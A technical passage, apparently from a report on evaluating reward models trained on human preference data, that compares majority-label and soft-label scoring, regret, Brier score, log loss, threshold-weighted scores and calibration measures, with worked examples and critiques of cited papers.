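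When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same vote for 50 passes instead of redrawing it, cross-entropy rose to 0.669, probably because the classifiers memorised individual votes over the repeated passes. Redrawing may matter less for reward models, which developers often train for only one pass.

If the data contains single votes, cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the preference fraction, whether the dissenting votes are errors or real preferences. This weakens the contrast that Halpern and colleagues draw between their own method, which aims to reproduce the observed fractions, and the usual cross-entropy training, which they describe as treating each comparison as a noisy observation of one true reward. The contrast is much sharper when the data contains majority labels, as it usually does.

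In practice, the best prediction for a majority label is usually less extreme than 0 or 1. The label often comes from a small panel, so it is partly random. If 60% of the population prefers the first response, a majority of three annotators will choose it with probability 0.65, a majority of five with probability 0.68, and a majority of 25 with probability 0.85. These probabilities are also the predictions that minimize expected cross-entropy against those panels' labels. A model also can't distinguish every pair, so its best prediction for pairs it can't tell apart is the fraction whose majority label is 1. This helps explain why the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on aggregated labels had an average confidence of about 0.8 on diverging pairs, rather than 1.

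Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out how quickly the overconfidence grows with the number of annotators. They study a linear model whose parameters have a direction, which determines the label the model picks, and a length, which determines how confident it is. In their simplest setting, all annotators choose according to the same logistic formula. A model fitted to all the votes then recovers both the direction and the length. A model fitted to the majority labels of m annotators recovers the direction, but its length grows roughly in proportion to √m. Adding annotators therefore makes the model's probabilities more overconfident, even though the majority labels become more reliable.

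They also found that majority labels have an advantage when the annotators don't follow the formula that the model assumes. Adding annotators then still helps a model fitted to majority labels to find the right direction, but no longer helps a model fitted to all the votes. This is a reason to train on majority labels when developers need the model only to pick an option and doubt that the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. In experiments on two real datasets and one large semi-synthetic one, however, the models fitted to majority labels made more classification errors and were less well calibrated.

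### What changes when the labels are single votes

Whether a hard label is a majority label or a single vote also affects accuracy and squared error. The table below gives scores for the same models A, B and C on other kinds of hard label. The values for single votes are averages over all possible votes.

| Score | A | B | C | Exact model | Order of A, B and C, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
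| Accuracy on single votes | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.575 | 0.775 | A, B, C |
| Squared error on majority labels | 0.002 | 0.158 | 0.171 | 0.083 | A, B, C |
| Squared error on single votes | 0.204 | 0.155 | 0.206 | 0.143 | B, A, C |
| Cross-entropy on single votes | 0.703 | 0.456 | 0.568 | 0.418 | B, C, A |

B is more accurate than C on single votes, although it was less accurate on majority labels. Accuracy on single votes is one minus the rate of disagreement with a random annotator, so its expected value always ranks models in the same order as regret. The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues reported against every annotator's label are therefore closer to regret than to majority accuracy, apart from the effect of ties.

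Squared error on majority labels has the same flaw as cross-entropy on majority labels: A does far better than the exact model. On single votes, the exact model is the best of the four, as it should be. The expected squared error for a single vote is

p(1 − p̂)² + (1 − p)p̂² = (p̂ − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part of the result is the Brier score, and the second is the variance of a single vote, which no model can change. *Judging with Confidence* uses this identity to prove that a model trained on single votes with a squared-error reward does best by reporting p.

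For both disagreement and cross-entropy, the expected score on single votes equals a score against the preference fraction plus a term that depends only on the annotators.

| Score on single votes | Part that depends on the model | Part that depends only on the annotators | The second part when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Regret | min(p, 1 − p) | 0.40 |
| Squared error | Brier score | p(1 − p) | 0.24 |
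| Cross-entropy | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Entropy of the votes | 0.67 |

The last part is the same for every model on a given test set, so it doesn't affect how the models rank, but it does affect comparisons between test sets. For example, a squared error of 0.24 per vote is the best possible score if every pair splits 60/40, but a poor one if the annotators agree on every pair.

A test set with one vote per pair can therefore rank models by regret or Brier score if it has enough pairs, even though the two-by-two table lists both measures under soft labels. But without an estimate of how much people disagree, it can't show how close the best model is to perfect.

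Statisticians call a score proper if its expected value is best when the model reports the true probability, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. On single votes, squared error and cross-entropy are strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly so, because reporting 0.6 or 0.99 leads to the same pick. With majority labels, the true probability is the probability that the majority label is 1, so none of these scores rewards reporting the preference fraction.

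### Several scores for soft labels and soft predictions

The two-by-two table names only the Brier score for soft labels and soft predictions, but cross-entropy also works with soft labels. It is enough to put p in the place of y:

−[p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)]

This is the expected cross-entropy on single votes from the table above, and it can be split into two parts. The first is the entropy of the votes, −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when annotators are evenly divided. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's prediction to the preference fraction:

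KL = p ln(p / p̂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p̂))

The KL divergence is zero only if p̂ equals p. On a 60/40 pair, a prediction of 0.95 has a cross-entropy of 1.23, of which 0.67 is entropy and 0.56 is divergence. With a hard label, the entropy is zero, so the cross-entropy and the divergence are equal. Training on either score gives the same model, because the entropy doesn't depend on the model.

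Halpern and colleagues' general formula for training on soft labels allows any proper loss, and they point out that soft-label cross-entropy matches the true log-likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. They chose squared error because it suits how they build their ensemble, in which each new reward model learns the remaining gap between the ensemble's prediction and the observed fraction. They add that cross-entropy could also be used this way.

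The choice between KL divergence and the Brier score can change which model looks better. The average KL divergence is 0.29 for model A, 0.04 for B and 0.15 for C. B is best on both scores, but C is clearly better than A on KL divergence and slightly worse on the Brier score. C's biggest error is a prediction of 0.40 where the fraction is 0.9. A's biggest errors are predictions of 0.95 where the fraction is 0.6, so A gives a probability of 0.05 to a response that 40% of people prefer. KL divergence depends heavily on such small probabilities, while squared error depends only on the distance between the prediction and the fraction.

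A prediction of exactly 1 has an infinite cross-entropy if even one annotator disagrees, whereas its squared error can't exceed 1. This is why *Judging with Confidence* limits predictions to between 0.001 and 0.999 when it uses the logarithmic score as a training reward, which caps the penalty from any one vote at about 6.9. The Brier score is safer for a test set with a few careless annotators. Cross-entropy is more useful if the most important error to catch is confidently ignoring a minority.

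*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) reports three scores of this kind for texts that annotators judged to be abusive or not: soft-label cross-entropy, a "Soft Brier Score" and the Manhattan distance. With two possible labels, the Manhattan distance is twice the absolute difference between p̂ and p.

Predicting the preference fraction p minimizes absolute error when the label is p itself, but not when the labels are single votes. On a 60/40 pair labeled with single votes, the expected absolute error is 0.48 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.40 for a prediction of 1. Developers who switch from soft labels to single votes can keep using squared error or cross-entropy, but absolute error would give the best score to an overconfident model.

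### The same name for different scores

The names "Brier" and "cross-entropy" often don't show which labels a paper used. *Judging with Confidence*, for example, reports squared error twice. Its "MSE" compares predictions with soft labels, which is what we call the Brier score here. Its "Brier" compares predictions with majority labels and leaves out ties. The labels come from ten votes per test pair by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, under randomly chosen personas, so they don't show what human annotators would prefer.

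The two scores give conflicting results for two of the paper's methods, temperature scaling and reinforcement learning with the logarithmic score as the reward. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme without changing its picks.

| Base model | Method | Squared error on soft labels | Squared error on majority labels | Agreement with majority |
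|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.122 | 0.807 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reinforcement learning | 0.093 | 0.117 | 0.855 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.740 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.824 |

For both base models, temperature scaling scores better on soft labels and reinforcement learning scores better on majority labels. The difference on soft labels is tiny for Qwen, and the two scores cover slightly different pairs because one leaves out ties. The "MSE" column, which uses soft labels, shows that temperature scaling matched the preference fractions better, but someone who read only the "Brier" column, which uses majority labels, would conclude that reinforcement learning had.

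*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) separates the two kinds of score. Kohli trained language models on ChaosNLI, in which 100 annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version learned from majority labels and another from the full distribution of votes.

| Score | Labels used for scoring | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
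|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Majority | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Expected calibration error | Majority | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Brier score | Soft | 0.118 | 0.079 |
| KL divergence | Soft | 0.226 | 0.136 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When measured against majority labels, it is almost three times as high for the model trained on soft labels, even though that model is closer to the annotators on both soft-label scores. Kohli gives the example of an item on which 62% of annotators choose the same answer. A model that predicts 0.62 for that answer matches the annotators perfectly, but it appears underconfident because the majority label treats the answer as correct.

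The Brier scores in this table are also on a different scale from Kohli's. Kohli follows a common convention and adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers. With two answers, the errors are equal and opposite, so the sum is 2(p̂ − p)², and model A's Brier score would double from 0.062 to 0.124.

The evidence on squared error against majority labels is more mixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compares soft-label and hard-label training for four methods. Soft-label training slightly increased this error for the three baselines, for example from 0.772 to 0.788, and reduced it for the paper's own method from 0.847 to 0.826, though both of that method's values were worse than any baseline's. The paper attributes its method's poor scores to predictions that follow the annotators' distribution and so put less probability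 on the majority's answer. That explanation is plausible, but a model that was unsure of everything would also score badly on majority labels, and only a comparison with the annotators' actual votes can distinguish the two cases.

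## How are regret and the Brier score related?

Regret and the Brier score rank models A, B and C from the four-pair example differently, but the two scores are closely related. For a model that makes hard predictions, the difference between them depends only on the annotators. For soft predictions, a low Brier score guarantees low regret, but the converse doesn't hold. The Brier score is also an average of regrets, one for each share of annotators that someone might require before acting on a prediction.

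### The floor for hard predictions

Suppose a model can predict only 0 or 1, and take a pair on which p is at least 0.5. If the model picks the first response, its squared error is (1 − p)². If it picks the second, its squared error is p². No hard prediction can do better than the smaller of these two numbers, so the floor for hard predictions is

Floor = min(p², (1 − p)²)

The majority's choice has exactly this error. The other pick exceeds it by

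p² − (1 − p)² = (p − (1 − p)) × (p + (1 − p)) = 2p − 1

because the second factor equals 1. This is the majority's margin, and therefore the regret of the wrong pick. The same steps work with the responses swapped when p is below 0.5, so for every hard prediction

Squared error = floor + regret

On a 60/40 pair, the floor is 0.16 and the wrong pick has a squared error of 0.36. The difference is the regret, 0.20.

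The identity also holds for averages over a test set. If A, B and C rounded their predictions to 0 or 1, their Brier scores would be 0.0825, 0.1825 and 0.2825. Each score is the average floor of 0.0825 plus the model's regret, which is 0 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for C. For hard predictions, the two scores always rank models in the same order, so computing both is unnecessary.

Soft predictions can go below the floor. Without rounding, model B's Brier score is 0.0125, far below the average floor of 0.0825.

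Halpern and colleagues compare their ensembles with the "theoretically optimal single deterministic reward", which always picks the majority's choice, so its Brier score equals the floor. A real reward function may not reach that floor. In the earlier cycle of three responses, where every majority was two thirds, the floor is 1/9 on each pair and the average regret is at least 1/9, so the best Brier score a reward function can achieve with hard predictions is 2/9.

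An ensemble can score below the floor because its p̂ is the share of its members that prefer the first response, which can lie between 0 and 1. Halpern and colleagues prove that an ensemble can reach a Brier score of ε with a number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε. To see why so few are needed, suppose we draw k annotators at random and use each one's preferences as a reward function. The share of them who prefer the first response has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, that is at most 0.01, however large the population.

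On a 60/40 pair, averaging the votes of two random annotators gives a lower expected squared error (0.12) than the best hard prediction (0.16). On a 90/10 pair it takes ten annotators, because the best hard prediction has a squared error of only 0.01. Most of an ensemble's advantage therefore comes from pairs on which annotators are closely divided. The argument shows that a small ensemble exists but not how to build one, since that would require annotators' complete preferences, which nobody has.

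### How a low Brier score limits regret

A soft prediction causes regret only if p̂ and p are on opposite sides of 0.5. In that case 0.5 lies between them, so p is at least as close to 0.5 as it is to p̂. Regret is twice the distance from p to 0.5, which gives

Regret = 2|p − 0.5| ≤ 2|p̂ − p|

If p̂ and p are on the same side, regret is zero and can't exceed the right-hand side either. Averaged over pairs, regret is at most twice the mean absolute error. A mean absolute error is never larger than the square root of the mean squared error, so

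Mean regret ≤ 2 × √(Brier score)

A Brier score of 0.01 guarantees a mean regret of at most 0.2. To halve that bound to 0.1, a developer has to cut the Brier score to a quarter of its value, 0.0025.

The bound is often loose. Model B's Brier score allows a mean regret of up to 0.22, and its actual regret is 0.10. Model A's allows up to 0.50, and its actual regret is zero. But the bound can't be tightened without more information. If every pair splits 60/40 and a model always predicts just under 0.5, its Brier score is about 0.01 and its regret is 0.2, which is about the most that score allows.

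Majority accuracy gives some of that information. If the model picks the wrong response on a share m of the pairs, applying the same reasoning to those pairs alone shows that mean regret over all pairs is at most 2√(m × Brier score). With a Brier score of 0.01 and a majority accuracy of 90%, m is 0.1 and mean regret is at most 0.063.

The square root is needed because of pairs that are almost evenly split. If p is 0.45 and p̂ is 0.55, the regret is 0.10, ten times the squared error of 0.01. If p is 0.495 and p̂ is 0.505, the regret is 0.01, a hundred times the squared error of 0.0001. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, derives the same bound and proves that no fixed multiple of the Brier score could replace it.

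The guarantee is stronger when the test set has no such pairs. If no pair is closer than 75/25, a model picks the wrong response only when its prediction is off by at least 0.25, so mean regret is at most eight times the Brier score. Preference data with a lot of disagreement will rarely meet that condition.

Switching to another score doesn't remove the square root either. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of strictly proper scores, the guaranteed bound on the error in the probabilities can't shrink faster than the square root of the score's distance from its best value.

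This square root also weakens Halpern and colleagues' theorem about outliers, which limits how much weight an ensemble with a Brier score of ε can give to reward functions that disagree with most people. For any β of at least 2, the ensemble gives a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1) to functions whose disagreement with a random annotator exceeds β times the lowest possible disagreement, plus (β + 1)√ε.

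Suppose the Brier score is 0.01, the lowest possible disagreement is 0.2 and β is 3. The cutoff is then 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. No function can disagree with people more than 100% of the time, so the theorem rules out no functions. With a Brier score of 0.0001, the cutoff falls to 0.64, which is more useful, but predictions must typically be within 0.01 of the preference fraction to achieve that score.

Low regret guarantees much less about the Brier score. If 51% of people prefer the first response and the model predicts 1, its regret is zero but its squared error is 0.24. A model with zero regret can have a Brier score of almost 0.25. A model that always predicted 0.5 would score at most 0.25, so zero regret guarantees hardly anything about how accurate the predicted probabilities are.

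### From one threshold to all of them

Regret assumes that a system picks the first response whenever p̂ is above 0.5. Some uses call for a different threshold. Suppose a system acts on the first response, for example by showing it in place of an older one, only if p̂ exceeds some threshold c. A random annotator either wants the action or doesn't, and mistakes have these costs:

| | Annotator wants the action | Annotator doesn't want it |
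|---|---|---|
| System acts | 0 | c |
| System doesn't act | 1 − c | 0 |

Acting has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and not acting has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. The difference is

c(1 − p) − (1 − c)p = c − p

Acting is therefore the cheaper choice exactly when p is greater than c. A system that knew p would always choose correctly. A system that relies on p̂ chooses wrongly only when c lies between p and p̂, and the mistake then costs |p − c| more than the right choice. Doubling this excess cost gives a regret for each threshold:

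Regret at threshold c = 2|p − c| if c lies between p and p̂, and 0 otherwise

At c = 0.5, this is regret as defined earlier. The doubling is needed because each mistake at c = 0.5 counts as only one half, whereas ordinary regret counts each disagreement as 1.

The table below applies the formula to a 60/40 pair. It compares model B's prediction of 0.45 with model A's prediction of 0.95.

| Threshold c | Regret if p̂ = 0.45 | Regret if p̂ = 0.95 |
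|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 | 0.0225 | 0.1225 |

The averages in the last row are the squared errors of the two predictions. On a graph of regret against c, regret is highest next to p̂, where it equals 2|p̂ − p|, and falls in a straight line to zero at p. This forms a triangle with a base of |p̂ − p| and a height of 2|p̂ − p|, so its area is (p̂ − p)². Because the thresholds run from 0 to 1, this area is also the average regret. For p = 0.6 and p̂ = 0.45, the base is 0.15 and the height is 0.30, so the area is 0.0225.

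The Brier score is therefore regret averaged over all thresholds, with equal weight on each. Model B's prediction leads to mistakes only for a narrow band of thresholds that includes 0.5, while Model A's leads to mistakes for a much wider band that excludes 0.5.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) traces this way of writing a score to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, which Schervish generalised in 1989. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) adds that Savage interpreted the threshold as a rate of substitution in 1971, and that Schervish recognised that each threshold corresponds to a decision with its own ratio of costs.

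Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, is a weighted sum of the threshold costs, and the weights determine the score completely. Reid and Williamson show that the weight at each threshold is minus the second derivative of the lowest achievable expected score, as a function of p.

The previous section already gave these functions for the scores on single votes. They are the parts that depend only on the annotators.

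| Score on single votes | Lowest expected score | Weight on the excess cost at threshold c |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a random annotator | min(p, 1 − p) | All at c = 0.5 |
| Squared error | p(1 − p) | 2 at every threshold |
| Cross-entropy | Entropy of the votes | 1/(c(1 − c)) |

The second derivative of p(1 − p) is −2 everywhere, so the Brier score weights every threshold equally. The function min(p, 1 − p) is two straight lines that meet at 0.5. A straight line has a second derivative of zero, so all the weight is at 0.5. Without the doubling, a weight of 1 at every threshold would give half the squared error, which is why some papers' formulas differ by a factor of two.

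### Why log loss punishes extreme predictions

Log loss (cross-entropy) weights each threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99, whereas the Brier score uses a weight of 2 at every threshold. Integrating the excess costs over thresholds with the log loss weights gives the KL divergence from p̂ to p.

These weights also explain why A did worse than C on KL divergence but not on the Brier score. A's predictions of 0.95 on the 60/40 pairs cause the most regret at thresholds close to 0.95, where log loss has a weight of 21. C's prediction of 0.40 on the 90/10 pair causes the most regret at thresholds close to 0.40, where the weight is about 4.

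In a Bradley-Terry model, a threshold of c on p̂ is equivalent to a threshold of ln(c/(1 − c)) on the difference between the two reward scores. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a difference of 0.85, and 0.95 corresponds to 2.94. As Flores and colleagues point out, log loss gives equal weight to equal steps in this difference. The Brier score gives more weight to small differences, with half its weight between −1.1 and 1.1.

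Log loss, however, can't be the average regret of any population of users. Sharma notes that its weights over thresholds add up to infinity, so no probability distribution could produce them.

Because the weight in log loss is never below 4, the KL divergence is always at least twice the squared error. Together with the earlier bound, this means that mean regret is at most √(2 × mean KL divergence). A mean divergence of 0.02 gives the same guarantee as a Brier score of 0.01. *On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (Tan and Zhang, 2021) extends Reid and Williamson's bounds from two options to any number, so ties could have their own category.

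### What a threshold means for preferences

The usual task of picking one of two responses has a threshold of 0.5 because disappointing someone who prefers the first response is as bad as disappointing someone who prefers the second. Most evaluations of classifiers make the same assumption. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy, while proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers.

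Other decisions need other thresholds. A developer might replace an existing response only if at least 70% of people prefer the new one, perhaps because users have come to rely on the old one. With c = 0.7, an unwanted replacement counts as a loss of 0.7 and a missed improvement as a loss of 0.3, so the developer treats the first mistake as about 2.3 times as bad as the second.

Flagging contested pairs involves two thresholds. Suppose showing someone the response they like less has a loss of 1, and flagging a pair, perhaps to offer both responses, has a loss of 0.3 whatever the person prefers. If p is the probability that the person prefers the first response, the expected loss is 1 − p for picking the first and p for picking the second. Flagging therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. The regret of a wrong decision is the sum of the regrets at these two thresholds.

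These decisions favour different predictions for the 60/40 pair:

| Decision | Best choice when p = 0.6 | Choice if p̂ = 0.45 | Choice if p̂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one response | First | Second | First |
| Replace only if 70% prefer the new response | Keep the old one | Keep the old one | Replace |
| Flag if p is between 0.3 and 0.7 | Flag | Flag | Pick the first |

The overconfident prediction is better only for the first decision. A developer who expects to use one model for all three decisions learns little about the other two from regret at 0.5.

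In most preference data, the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Swapping them turns p into 1 − p, so a score should give thresholds c and 1 − c the same weight. Regret, the Brier score and log loss all do this. Unequal weights make sense only when the order matters, for example when the second response is always the one already in use.

### Restricting the range of thresholds

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that, for medical tests, the Brier score averages over thresholds that nobody uses. Doctors deciding on a biopsy might act at a cancer risk of 5% or 20%, but none would wait until the risk reached 90%. For preference models, half of the Brier score's weight is on thresholds below 0.25 or above 0.75. Some of those are reasonable, since a developer may demand near-unanimity before a risky change, but it is hard to think of a reason to replace a response when only 5% of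 people prefer the new one.

Flores and colleagues reproduced the 2017 example with a million simulated patients, 20% of whom had the disease. A highly specific test, which rarely gives false alarms, had the best Brier score of the eight strategies (0.14). A highly sensitive test, which rarely misses a case, scored 0.41. But at a threshold of 5%, the sensitive test was the most useful of the eight, and the specific test was less useful than treating everyone.

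Their reply is to keep the averaging but restrict it to a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. With thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test came out best. The calculation is short. First, move any value below a up to a and any value above b down to b, an operation called clipping. The paper does this with hard labels. With the preference fraction in their place, the score for one pair is

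[(clip(p̂) − p)² − (clip(p) − p)²] / (b − a)

This is the average regret over thresholds between a and b. If a is 0 and b is 1, clipping has no effect and the formula gives the ordinary squared error. As a and b both approach 0.5, the score approaches ordinary regret.

The table shows how the restriction affects models A, B and C.

| Range of thresholds | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
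| 0.5 only (regret) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.131 | A, B, C |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.078 | B, A, C |
| 0 to 1 (Brier score) | 0.062 | 0.0125 | 0.063 | B, A, C |

The ranking of A and B reverses when the range of thresholds reaches 0.25 to 0.75. A is the better choice for someone who will only use thresholds inside that range, even though it is overconfident.

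Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer risk. Guidelines disagree about when to recommend preventive treatment, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. They compared four models, one of which they adjusted to focus on a threshold of 2%. That model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, but the best within the guidelines' range, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. This is one dataset, with an unusually narrow range taken from published guidelines. Developers of preference models would have to choose and defend a range themselves.

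The paper's formulas use a different definition of regret. Flores and colleagues measure how much a model's loss exceeds that of perfectly predicting every label. This report, like Reid and Williamson and like Sharma, measures how much it exceeds the loss of the best decision that someone who knew p could make. On a 60/40 pair with a threshold of 0.5, 40% of annotators disagree with the choice of a model that predicts exactly 0.6, and each disagreement adds a loss of 0.5. Flores and colleagues' regret is therefore 0.2, although no model could do better. As with scores on single votes, this extra amount doesn't affect how models rank.

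The paper's Theorem 2.4 also lacks a factor of two. It equates the Brier score on hard labels with the average of this regret over all thresholds. But if the label is 0 and the model predicts 1, the squared error is 1. The system acts at every threshold and its regret is c each time, which averages 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix correctly ends with twice the average regret.

The formula for a restricted range has the same error. In the simulated example, treating nobody misses the 20% of patients who are ill, at a cost of 1 − c each. The average cost over thresholds from 5% to 20% is 0.175, but the paper lists 0.35, twice the correct value. The missing factor doesn't change which model is best. The restricted version of log loss has a more visible error, a reversed sign that makes the costs negative.

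Flores and colleagues prove that, even with the formulas corrected, scores over a restricted range are proper but no longer strictly proper. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, a model gets a perfect score for predicting 0.71 on a pair where 99% of people agree, and also for predicting 0.99 where only 71% do. The scores don't detect overconfidence outside the range, which is a problem if someone later uses the model with a higher threshold.

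A less drastic option is to reduce the weight on extreme thresholds without removing it. In 2009, Hand proposed a weighting that peaks at 0.5 and falls smoothly to zero at 0 and 1. This keeps the score strictly proper and suits preference models that are mostly used to pick between responses. Flores and colleagues prefer a fixed range because experts can name plausible limits more easily than describe a whole distribution.

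Sharma gives every threshold a minimum weight and adds more where users are likely to act. The paper, a preprint written with AI assistance, reports two experiments on simulated data. They suggest that the choice of weights may matter less for training than for evaluation. When the model could represent the true probabilities, ordinary log loss led to the lowest worst-case regret. When it couldn't, Sharma's weighting and the plain Brier score both reduced that regret from 0.0177 under log loss to 0.0170.

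## Is a low Brier score the same as good calibration?

A low Brier score guarantees good calibration, but the reverse isn't true. A preference model is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it gives the same p̂, the average preference fraction equals p̂. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for 100 pairs. On half of them, 95% of people prefer the first response, and on the other half, 45% do. The average is 0.7, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these pairs, even though it is off by 0.25 on each one.

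Halpern and colleagues use "calibration" in a stricter sense. Their "pairwise calibration" requires an ensemble's p̂ to match the preference fraction on every pair, and they use "calibration error" for the whole mean squared gap between the two, which is the Brier score. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) define calibration for pairs in the usual, averaged sense. If a model gives each person in a group a 0.7 probability of preferring rock to pop, 70% of the group should prefer rock. A model can meet this standard and still have a large calibration error in Halpern and colleagues' sense.

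### A calibrated model can be useless

In most preference data, the order of the two responses is arbitrary. If we count each pair in both orders, it contributes p and 1 − p, so the average preference fraction is 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, though its predictions don't show which response annotators prefer in any pair. Its Brier score on the earlier four-pair example is 0.1075, much higher than the 0.063 of model C, the worst of the three models.

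Counting both orders matters because the listing order can affect measured calibration. If a test set always lists the majority's choice first, as that example does, the average preference fraction is 0.775, and the same model looks underconfident by 0.275. A model that always predicted 0.775 would then look calibrated only because of the listing order.

### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into a part for calibration, a part for resolution and a constant. Kohli extends the formula to soft labels. Put all the pairs with the same prediction into one group, and let

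- w be the group's share of all pairs,
- m be the average preference fraction in the group,
- M be the average preference fraction over all pairs, which is 0.5 when each pair counts in both orders.

Then

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + constant

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | Sum over groups of w(p̂ − m)² |
| Resolution | Sum over groups of w(m − M)² |
| Constant | Average over pairs of (p − M)² |

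Every pair in a group has the same prediction p̂, so the mean squared gap is (p̂ − m)² plus the variance of the preference fractions inside the group, where m is their mean. The variance inside the groups equals the total variance minus the resolution, which is the variance between groups. The variance inside the groups can't be negative, so calibration error can't exceed the Brier score, and a low Brier score therefore guarantees good calibration.

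The constant depends only on the annotators and the choice of pairs. When each pair is counted in both orders, the constant is 0.25 if the annotators agree on every pair and 0 if they split evenly on every pair. On single votes it is always 0.25, because it also includes the variance of the votes.

The table shows the formula's results for the four-pair example, counting both orders of each pair. The constant is 0.1075. One model in the table gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.775 on every pair.

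| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 0 | 0.1075 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.0125 | 0.1075 | 0.0125 |
| 0.775 for the majority's choice | 0 | 0.0756 | 0.0319 |
| Model A | 0.0469 | 0.0925 | 0.0619 |
| Model C | 0.0215 | 0.0658 | 0.0631 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.1075 |

Three of these models are perfectly calibrated, with Brier scores from 0 to 0.1075. Model B is not calibrated but beats two of them.

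Models A and C have almost the same Brier score, but A would be much easier to repair because most of its score is calibration error. Replacing its predictions of 0.95 with 0.70 and its predictions of 0.99 with 1 would cut the score to 0.015. Correcting C's calibration would leave its score at 0.042, because C gives a probability of 0.60 both to responses that 60% of people prefer and to one that only 10% prefer, and relabelling the predictions can't separate those cases.

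Resolution depends partly on whether a model picks the majority's side, not only on whether it can tell which pairs divide people. The model that always gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.775 has the same confidence on every pair, but it reaches 70% of the maximum resolution simply by picking the right side. It is a counterexample to Kohli's expectation that a model with the same uncertainty about every item will have a resolution close to zero.

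Real models rarely give exactly the same prediction twice, so developers group similar predictions into bins. The formula is then only approximate, because it leaves out differences between predictions in the same bin.

### Expected calibration error against majority labels

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. It sorts test items into bins by the model's confidence, which is the probability that the model gives to its own pick. In each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of picks that are correct, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

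ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a bin holds 100 items with confidence between 0.8 and 1.0, and their average confidence is 0.9. If the model gets 90 of them right, the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

The ECE formula needs a definition of "correct", and the standard choice is agreement with the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, object that this penalises a model for reporting the annotators' distribution exactly, as in the earlier example of an item with a 62% majority. Such a model always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 1 in every bin, and ECE counts any confidence below 1 as error.

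For such a model, ECE is one minus the average majority share, however the predictions are binned. In the four-pair example, the exact model has an ECE of 0.225, while the overconfident model A has an ECE of only 0.04. Going by the majority shares that Halpern and colleagues report, a model that exactly reproduced the observed fractions would have an ECE of roughly 0.26 on HelpSteer2 and 0.16 on Reddit TL;DR.

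Baan and colleagues tested the objection on ChaosNLI, where 100 annotators judged how the two sentences in each item are related. Its creators chose items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, so disagreement is more common than in ordinary data. Baan and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on a standard dataset of such sentence pairs, tested it on the roughly 1,500 ChaosNLI items drawn from the same source, and then applied temperature scaling. The last column is for a model that reports the exact distribution of the 100 votes.

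| Score | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Exact human distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE on majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Share of items with all three answers in the right order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average gap in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average distance from the human distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

ECE ranks the exact distribution last, well behind a model that disagrees with the majority on a quarter of the items. The distance in the last row is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. With two answers, it equals |p̂ − p|.

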